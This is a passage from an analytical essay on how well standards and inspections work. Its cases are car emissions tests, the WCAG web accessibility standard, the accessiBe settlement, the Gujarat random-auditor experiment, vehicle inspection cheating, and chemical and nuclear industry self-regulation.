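Governments may reasonably decide to ask less of a struggling industry, but they can do that by relaxing the target. In November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to lower the required cut in new cars' emissions by 2035 from 100 per cent to 87.5 per cent (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). That vote also followed heavy pressure from carmakers and governments (Euronews, *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets*, 2026), but anyone can see how far the committee lowered the target. Delaying the correction leaves the target unchanged but lets carmakers meet it more easily with inaccurate figures, which also mislead buyers about their fuel bills. The Commission hopes longer electric ranges will help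 drivers use less fuel, and they could, but only if drivers charge their cars.

EU law also requires the Commission to assess, by the end of 2026, a correction that would not depend on the hybrid formula. From 2030, it would adjust each carmaker's results if its gap grew. In a simple version, if a carmaker's gap rose from 18 to 22 per cent, its official average would be multiplied by 1.22/1.18, so 90 grams would count as about 93. The carmaker would then gain very little by using the freedom in the test rules to lower its official figure.

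Díaz and colleagues argue that the fuel meters would allow the EU to start the mechanism in 2027. When their study appeared in June 2026, the Commission still had to publish its method. The mechanism would also only stop the gap between test and road emissions from growing, so a carmaker that began with a large gap could keep it.

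## Has the main web accessibility standard made websites usable by disabled people?

Nobody routinely records whether a blind customer managed to book a train ticket online, the way meters in new European cars record fuel use. Accessibility laws therefore rely heavily on a written standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG).

WCAG comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which also hosted the failed talks on tracking. W3C published the first version in 1999, version 2.0 in 2008 and the current version, 2.2, in 2023. The working group that writes WCAG includes technology companies, accessibility specialists and disability organisations, so the standard is less clearly industry-led than the payment card standard. Anyone can comment on a draft, and the group replies in public, but only its members can formally object.

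The standard is a set of requirements called success criteria. One requires that visitors be able to do everything with a keyboard, because some people can't control a mouse. Another requires a text description for every meaningful image, so that blind users can hear what it shows through a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA. Version 2.2 has 55 criteria at levels A and AA, and a site that claims AA must meet all of them that apply to it. Nearly every accessibility law requires AA, according to Disability World. W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole sites because some content can't meet it.

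A criterion's level (A, AA or AAA) depends on how essential it is and how easily developers can meet it, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* against accessiBe, a seller of accessibility software. But W3C's *Summary of Issues, Revisions, and Rationales for Changes to WCAG 2.0* (2007) states that every criterion is essential to some users. Laws that stop at AA therefore give little help to people who depend on an AAA criterion.

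### A number for contrast, but none for clear writing

Every criterion must also be testable. Vanderheiden (2006), the working group's co-chair, explained why in a November letter to critics of the version 2.0 draft, *Letter of invitation re cognitive language and learning aspects of WCAG 2.0*. The group wanted an international standard that sites could show they had met, and people had largely ignored the rules in version 1.0 that nobody could verify. But Vanderheiden also admitted that the group had left out many proposals it considered important because it couldn't think of a reliable way to check them.

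Two rules from version 1.0, neither of which defined a threshold for compliance, show the effect. One, with the lowest of three priorities, called for "sufficient contrast" between text and background. The other, with the highest priority, was to "use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content".

Contrast turned out to be easy to measure:

contrast = (brightness of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (brightness of the darker colour + 0.05)

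Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Version 2.0 requires a contrast of at least 4.5 for ordinary text at level AA. Grey text with a brightness of 0.18 on a white page has a contrast of 1.05/0.23, or about 4.6, and passes. A slightly paler grey, at 0.20, has a contrast of 4.2 and fails.

Unlike contrast, the clearest and simplest language can't be measured with a formula. W3C's *Comparison of WCAG 1.0 Checkpoints to WCAG 2.0, in Numerical Order* shows that the contrast rule moved up to AA. The plain language rule has no direct successor. The nearest criterion requires a simpler version or extra material when a text is too hard for someone with a lower secondary education. That is testable, but the group also wanted A and AA criteria to be achievable on all sites. A physics journal could hardly comply, so the criterion was placed at AAA. 4 Syllables' *Content still king?* complained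 that readable writing "now seems optional".

Level A requires a page's code to identify the language the page is in. A tax office could still meet level AA with forms that few taxpayers understand, as long as the code correctly identifies them as English. Juicy Studio pointed out this oddity in the 2006 draft.

The group's defence is reasonable, because the old plain language rule may have changed very little, whereas a designer can use the contrast figure to win an argument with a client. But people with learning disabilities lose more from this choice than people with poor eyesight do.

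Seeman (2006), a member of the working group, formally objected on behalf of people with learning difficulties and cognitive limitations. Almost 60 organisations and individuals signed the objection, by Seeman's later count, including the British charity Mencap and Inclusion Europe. The signatories said the draft largely ignored these difficulties and limitations, despite its claim to address them. They feared that designers who believed the claim wouldn't look for better guidance elsewhere, and they asked W3C to withdraw the claim and commit to further work.

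The group invited its critics to discuss the draft, and some argued that testability wasn't essential and kept out good techniques. In May 2007 Guarino Reid, Vanderheiden and Cooper (2007) replied that the group would now state in the text that WCAG met only some of these needs. The group had also added three criteria, covering section headings, instructions for filling in forms, and letting people correct what they submit. The criterion on section headings ended up at AAA. W3C has since published separate advice in *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities*, but sites can conform to WCAG without following it.

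The objectors' main success was getting the standard described more honestly. The group's insistence on rules that anyone could check explains this result well enough, and nothing in these exchanges suggests that companies blocked stricter rules to save money.

### What blind users struggled with

Even a well-tested criterion helps only if it addresses a problem that people actually have. Power, Freire and colleagues, in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), asked 32 blind people to carry out ordinary tasks on 16 websites, such as finding out about council tax or booking concert tickets. Ten people tried each site, describing aloud what they were doing and rating every problem they met. The researchers recorded 1,383 instances of problems and checked each against WCAG 2.0:

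| Did a WCAG 2.0 criterion clearly address the problem? | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| No | 49.6% |
| Yes, but the page did not meet it | 42.0% |
| Yes, and the page met it | 8.4% |

The second row suggests that better compliance could have prevented up to 42 per cent of the problems, although the researchers couldn't tell how many it would have solved. The third row shows that compliance sometimes isn't enough. Users couldn't tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of those the page met the criterion on links. Some videos came with a written description, which level A accepts, but users wanted a spoken one.

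Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that met WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. This is weak evidence that conformance makes no difference. Despite a wide search, the researchers found only one AA site and one AAA site, and they counted three sites that narrowly missed level A as meeting it. Based on the totals in their paper, the seven sites counted as conforming averaged 59 problems and the other nine averaged 108. The conforming sites may have been simpler, since the others included Ford and Ticketmaster. When the researchers left out Ticketmaster as an outlier, they found more problems on sites that broke more criteria.

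Critics objected to what the study counted as an accessibility problem. On a mailing list for specialists, Andrew Kirkpatrick agreed that the users had real problems but doubted that an accessibility standard should cover all of them. Watson (2012) replied that slow pages and broken links affect everybody, and that a rule against slow pages would be hard to write because it would have to specify for whom a page is too slow.

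The objection matters less than it seems to. Six categories of problems that WCAG 2.0 did not cover at all, including slow pages, broken links and information in unexpected places, account for 256 of the 1,383 problems. Excluding them raises the share that WCAG covered from 50 per cent to about 62. Power and colleagues also answered the objection by citing earlier research, which had found that blind people rated the problems they shared with sighted users as more severe. A sighted visitor can glance over a badly organised page, but someone using a screen reader may have to listen to much of it.

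Watson's point about testing is stronger, but the existing criteria are also hard to test. Power and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators failed to reach 80 per cent agreement on half of the WCAG 2.0 criteria. Even the experts missed 32 per cent of the true problems.

The study is old, and W3C has added criteria since. It also provides no evidence about deaf people or people with learning disabilities. A larger British investigation in 2004 included people with various disabilities and found that version 1.0 did not cover 45 per cent of the problems users reported.

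### A million home pages

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. In February 2026 its software found at least one WCAG failure on 95.9 per cent of them. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) puts the figure at 97.8 per cent in 2019 and 94.8 per cent in 2025. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 a year earlier, and WebAIM concluded that the web had become less accessible.

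Home pages also grew, from an average of 1,257 elements, such as images, buttons and blocks of text, in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. Errors therefore rose slightly more slowly than elements did, but that does little to help users, who have to get past every barrier however much else is on the page.

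The failure rate is a poor measure of progress because a page with one error fails just as a page with a hundred does. Suppose a page has 200 elements that could each contain an error, and its developers get 96 per cent of them right. The page will have eight errors on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.96 to the power of 200, or about 0.03 per cent. If the developers halve their error rate, the average falls to four, but the chance of an error-free page is still below 2 per cent. Users would meet half as many barriers, but the failure rate would hardly change. Real errors tend to cluster, so error-free pages are more common than this example suggests, but the failure rate would still understate much of the improvement.

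WebAIM (2025) found that 23.4 per cent of pages had five errors or fewer in 2025. It also found that, over several years, the better pages had improved while the worst had deteriorated.

Counting errors gives each one equal weight, although an unlabelled payment button can stop a blind customer from buying anything and a pale caption may only slow some readers down. Low-contrast text made up 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page in 2025. Automatic checks are also much better at finding a missing image description than a useless one. Of the images that had descriptions, 13.4 per cent had a questionable or repetitive one, such as the word "image".

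### Where somebody checks

Regulations from 2018 require British public bodies to make their websites accessible. The Government Digital Service (GDS) chooses sites to test against level AA and sends each organisation a report. The organisation usually has 12 weeks to fix the faults before GDS checks them again and passes the case to an equality regulator.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested 1,203 websites and 21 apps between January 2022 and September 2024 and found 29,787 problems, according to its *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024). Only 10 of the 1,151 sites that got a quick test of a few pages had no problems, and none of the 52 sites that got a full test met the standard. But organisations fixed 55.3 per cent of all the problems during the process. That total includes problems GDS couldn't recheck, for example because the page had gone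 or nobody replied. Organisations had fixed 79 per cent of the quick-test problems that GDS did recheck.

GDS also went back to some sites it had tested in 2020 or 2021. Among the 47 it could compare, the average fell from 3.3 problems per page to 2.0. Yet the number of sites that GDS judged acceptable at the end of the process was 23 both times. Six sites had moved up, six had moved down, and GDS referred 18 for possible enforcement on both occasions. (An acceptable site had either fixed its problems or had a short-term plan to do so.)

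The fall in problems per page suggests that monitoring has a lasting effect, but in the meantime GDS changed its methods and some organisations rebuilt their sites. GDS also found that organisations lost knowledge of the rules when staff left. The regulator for England, Scotland and Wales has mostly relied on letters warning of enforcement. It wrote to 93 bodies in England and Wales from January 2022, and 66 complied without further action.

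American federal agencies must also meet level AA. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, sites with .gov addresses, which state and local governments also use, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 71.2 for shopping sites. The law may explain part of this difference, but government sites also carry fewer advertisements and product pictures. *Councils lead UK on digital accessibility* (Horton, 2025) reports a marketing agency's study in which 8 per cent of British councils' sites needed improvement, compared with 48 per cent of all the sites studied. The agency used Google's automatic scores, so its results have the same limits as WebAIM's.

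Since 28 June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has imposed accessibility duties on many private businesses. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) contrasts the new law with the rise in errors that WebAIM found. But WebAIM scanned the pages only eight months after the law took effect, and most of them belonged to sites outside the EU. A fairer test would compare European online shops with similar American ones before and after June 2025.

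The United States has been slower to set rules for state and local governments. The Department of Justice began work on a web standard for them in 2010, dropped it in 2017 and adopted a rule in April 2024 that requires level AA of WCAG 2.1. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year.

Four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadlines to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. The change took effect immediately, and the public could comment only afterwards. University associations had asked for more time, and a federal office representing small businesses and small governments had warned about costs and a lack of technical staff. A congressman argued that AI still couldn't reliably convert science and mathematics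 material without human checks.

Disability organisations had wanted shorter deadlines, often arguing that the law already required accessible websites. The bodies that asked for the delay would have had to pay for work that other people needed, though they weren't companies protecting their profits. The department kept the technical requirement intact, so disabled residents got the same standard, but later.

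### One line of code

The Justice Department has never adopted a web standard for private businesses. Disabled customers can sue businesses under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and level AA of the accessibility standard is the usual benchmark. A lawsuit can force a business to fix its site, but the threat of one creates a market for anything that promises legal protection.

From 2019, accessiBe advertised such a product, a plug-in called accessWidget that a website owner could install with "one line of code". The company claimed that the plug-in would immediately meet 30 per cent of WCAG's requirements by letting visitors change things like fonts and colours. It said AI would deal with the other 70 per cent within 48 hours and then rescan the site every day. The plug-in cost $490 a year for a site with fewer than 1,000 pages.

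The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive advertising, alleged that accessiBe's plug-in often failed to fix basic parts of a page, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that the company paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including $1,900 for one on a web design site. In January 2025 the FTC announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle the case.

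A site owner who can't use a screen reader may not notice that the plug-in has failed, but disabled visitors do. Some of them turned to tools and guides for blocking accessiBe's product, according to Roselli (2025) in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*. The law firm Fredrikson says that scores of companies using accessiBe have also faced legal claims that their websites were inaccessible.

The FTC's final order bars accessiBe from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG. It doesn't require accessiBe's customers to repair their sites.

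## What changes when the tested firm no longer chooses and pays the tester?

accessiBe promised to rescan every website its software had repaired, so the company was checking its own work. An outside tester ought to be stricter, but the ones that online shops and carmakers choose and pay have let serious faults through. That doesn't prove the choice of tester was to blame, because neither industry had a comparison group whose testers somebody else had picked. Four economists created such a group in the Indian state of Gujarat.

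### Pollution readings just below the limit

From 1996, Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to get an environmental audit every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

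The rules already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

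Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
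3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the two readings of each pollutant:

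error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants, and dividing by it puts all the pollutants on one scale. A negative error means the auditor reported too little pollution.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that had hired their own auditors. The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The plants' own auditors had put 93 per cent of readings within the limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures also piled up just under the limit:

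| Who chose the auditor? | Auditors' readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Repeat readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings didn't pile up in the same place as the auditors', which counts against two other explanations for the pile-up. Plants could have saved money by cleaning their exhaust just enough to comply, or a captured regulator could have set the limit at a level they already met. In either case, the colleges should have found the same pattern. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so some plants may have run more cleanly on the day, but that would hardly put nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings in such a narrow range.

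Across all the pollutants, auditors the plants had chosen falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules the figure was about 5 per cent. Some audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked for both groups of plants at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it, which suggests that the difference was not just due to better auditors volunteering for the reformed scheme.

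About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The improvement was mainly in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For the usual measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30.

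The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of those plants stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10 per cent where pollution was less than 50 per cent above it.

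The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings nearly halves it, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

### Four changes at once

Each of the four changes affects a different part of an auditor's calculation about whether to report honestly. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients, each worth £1,000 a year in profit. If it truthfully reports that a plant is dirty, it loses that client's £1,000. If it files a false report and is caught, it loses its licence and all £15,000. Lying is therefore more profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 15.

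Doubling the profit on every client makes no difference by itself, because it doubles both what the auditor loses by being honest and what it loses by getting caught. If the auditor is assigned, the plant can no longer dismiss it for an honest report, but can still offer a bribe. With a 2 per cent chance of getting caught, any bribe above £300 is worth taking. Repeat measurements that increase the chance to 20 per cent would raise that threshold to £3,000, and doubling the auditor's profits as well would raise it to £6,000. Higher pay is therefore useful mainly when combined with assignment and repeat measurements.

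Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts of the reform separately, so every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The experiment therefore can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution reported by assigned auditors jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, and the estimate depends on how they modelled the trend before and after.

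Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain why the auditors became more honest. Audit firms working in both groups could have used the extra income to do better work for all their clients, but they were more honest only where the new rules applied. The higher fee also didn't make auditors much richer if they did the work. The fee was about 21,000 rupees above the market rate, while taking the measurements properly cost roughly 26,000 more than skipping them.

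### Garages that compete for drivers

Research on vehicle inspections addresses one part of this arrangement, the customer's freedom to choose another tester. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, so they can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. A satisfied driver may come back for repairs worth far more than the test.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this amounts to a little over 1 per cent fewer failures. The first rival seemed to matter about three times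 as much as the average one.

Competition was not randomly assigned, so places with many garages may differ from others in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. Competition shouldn't affect these garages because they have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

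Comparing older and newer cars provided a sharper test. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the memory of the car's computer, but this also resets self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. Cars built up to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so hiding a fault this way was harder in newer cars. Testers with more rivals nearby had higher pass rates for the older cars, but almost the same pass rates for the newer ones. Cleaner cars or better mechanics in areas with more testers wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

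Competition from one more rival explains only part of the leniency, because a garage with no close rival may still want to please its customers. In California, state officials tested cars at the roadside and did not penalise drivers whose cars failed. Hubbard (2001) reports in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that about 40 per cent of cars would have failed such a test, but private garages failed only about 20 per cent. New-car dealers, however, were no more lenient than the officials with recent models, which were repaired under warranty at no cost to the owner.

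Hubbard also found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one extra car a month reduced a garage's monthly profit from inspections by about $47.

A stricter limit doesn't solve this problem. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, a 2012 study of a state that tightened its emissions standards, found that over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed, too quickly for real repairs to explain it.

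In Mexico City some drivers paid for a pass directly. Technicians couldn't type in false figures, because computers at the city's 80 inspection centres recorded emissions automatically, so they entered the dirty car's details and connected the machine to a clean car. Oliva (2012), in a draft of *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found a way to detect this in 2003 records of 1.6 million vehicles. Different cars should give different readings, so a run of nearly identical readings under different number plates suggests that one clean car stood in for several dirty ones. By this measure, 63 of the 80 centres were cheating.

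In the published version, Oliva (2015) estimated that 9.6 per cent of car owners paid a bribe of about $20. The true share may be higher, because Oliva estimated how many cars would pass honestly from the results at centres with little sign of cheating, and owners of dirty cars probably avoided those centres. The government already inspected the centres without notice and required them to broadcast video of their work, but video can only confirm that a test took place and may not show whether the car being tested is the one recorded in the computer.

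### When the customer pays for the inspection

Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. Audits of factory working conditions are at least a partial exception. A clothing or toy brand that buys from a factory usually decides whether the factory needs an audit, and may pay for it or make the factory pay.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when a member had audited the factory before.

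Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. They also controlled for the number of previous audits, since a factory may improve between visits. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that a factory's record didn't affect the decision. But this rules out bias less reliably than random assignment would, because a brand might choose to pay for an audit when it has heard something worrying about the factory.

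Nobody repeated these inspections, either, so a longer list of factory violations could come from a more honest auditor or a fussier one. In Gujarat, a second reading showed which auditors were wrong. Missing violations is a more serious error than being too fussy. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions, and weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits.

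### Would assigned testers work elsewhere?

The conflict of interest behind the Gujarat results also exists in richer countries with stronger courts and regulators. In 2010, New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, visited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet Bennett and colleagues still found signs of cheating. The effects may well be smaller, though, where auditors run a greater risk of punishment.

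Gujarat's regulator had already shown it would punish plants, cutting off the utilities of about 10 per cent of them in the year before the experiment. But it lacked trustworthy information about which ones to punish, and the reform supplied it. Where a regulator rarely acts on a bad report, honest audits might leave pollution unchanged.

Another objection is that auditors have reputations to protect, so the careful ones should win business without any reform. Some evidence from Gujarat supports this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors that plants had hired for themselves. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could be due to chance. Its clients also faced about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties. The most likely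 reason is that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide.

Reputation kept a few honest auditors in business but didn't make the rest report accurately. Of the 17 auditors, 15 reported too little pollution on average, 7 of them by a margin too large to attribute to chance. A dirty plant that expects to fail wants an auditor known for leniency, just as a driver with an old car wants a lenient garage. Reputation therefore protects the public only if the people choosing the tester want accurate results.

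Random assignment also has costs. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they called these figures "far from definitive" and left out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. The balance of costs and benefits could be worse elsewhere. Oliva estimated that ending the bribery in Mexico City and charging more for repeat tests would cut emissions by 3,708 tons, but at a high cost to car owners.

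An assigned auditor may also know less about the firm. This matters little for a chimney, where a trained stranger can take the same sample as anyone else, but an auditor may need months to understand a bank's accounts or an AI developer's models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in such cases. But in the factory audits, auditors who returned to a factory reported fewer violations, so long assignments may weaken reporting. Better-trained teams reported more violations, which suggests that general skill and familiarity with one client have opposite effects. Random assignment removes only the familiarity, provided that the pool contains enough skilled auditors.

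However, distance from the firm isn't always an advantage. An auditor with no ties to the firm may be better at finding faults than at persuading managers to fix them. In a study of thousands of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that working conditions improved more when auditors were highly trained and when monitoring was cooperative, especially when both were true.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the colleges repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its audits, according to 3ie, a research funder that had supported the experiment. 3ie's summary of the new rules does not mention the central fund or the accuracy bonus. If plants kept paying the old market price, an honest auditor would still lose money on every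 textile plant it measured properly.

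## Can an industry police itself?

Gujarat's factories did not volunteer for stricter audits, but some industries have set up checks on their own members without a law requiring them. American nuclear operators founded an inspectorate in 1979, and chemical companies adopted a code of conduct ten years later. Car insurers instead began crash-testing cars, which another industry makes.

### A code without penalties

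In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and the industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Because chemical firms share a reputation, they have a reason to care about their competitors' accidents.

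Canadian chemical makers launched a code called Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One section required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

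King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

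Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly. Each year they fell behind non-members by about 0.045 standard deviations. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the code.

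The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than it looks. When King and Lenox compared each firm before and after it joined or left, they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. Few firms changed status after 1990, so that comparison rested on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Still, none of the comparisons showed that membership helped.

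### Why dirty firms wanted to join

A respectable label helps a company with a bad record more than one with a good record. After an accident, the company can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst companies when every company has the same label. Once the pressure on a dirty company eases, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

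Dirtier firms may also have had an innocent reason to join, since firms that hadn't yet made the cheap improvements could learn the most from competitors that had. Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mainly made chemicals also joined more often, which fits the idea that they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

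Members differed from non-members before they joined, so simply comparing the two groups can overstate or understate the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. Suppose local regulators are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there probably comes from membership.

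Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent, according to a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase from joining offset roughly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, the same researchers found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Their method would also exaggerate the harm if companies under pressure in one state moved their dirtiest work to another, and understate it if companies applied in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey.

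Self-regulation does seem to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both methods found one. One plausible reason is that firms had their own incentive to follow the safety advice, even though nobody enforced it, because an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, whereas slightly higher emissions may cost it nothing.

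### Certificates that changed little

The industry replied to the early research that the code had since replaced the old practices with a modern management system and was bringing in outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

Critics had asked for third-party certification, but it seems to have done very little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the change, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents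 at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. Even an honest audit of Responsible Care could only confirm that a company was managing its pollution in an orderly way. A company can have an excellent system for setting targets, keeping records and training staff, and still set itself an easy target. In Gujarat, the auditors measured what came out of the chimney, and there was a legal limit to compare it with.

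The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, has nearly 1,200 facilities under outside audit. Its members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent since 2017, but their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). The number of facilities reporting hazardous pollutants also rose, by 14 per cent. We can't tell whether the code affected these trends without the same figures for non-members.

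### Inspectors from other power stations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to it ever since. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and a staff of about 375, some of them on loan from power companies.

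INPO described how it works in *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 specialists watch people at work, examine maintenance and training, and put the control room crew through a simulated emergency. Many of them run similar equipment at other companies' plants, so they know where to look for problems. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the findings to the company's chief executive.

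A bad score has consequences that a bad year under Responsible Care did not:

1. Chief executives have to attend a meeting where they discuss the plant evaluations, so the head of a badly run plant faces the people whose business it endangers. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his two reactors and knew less about two of his coal-fired units.
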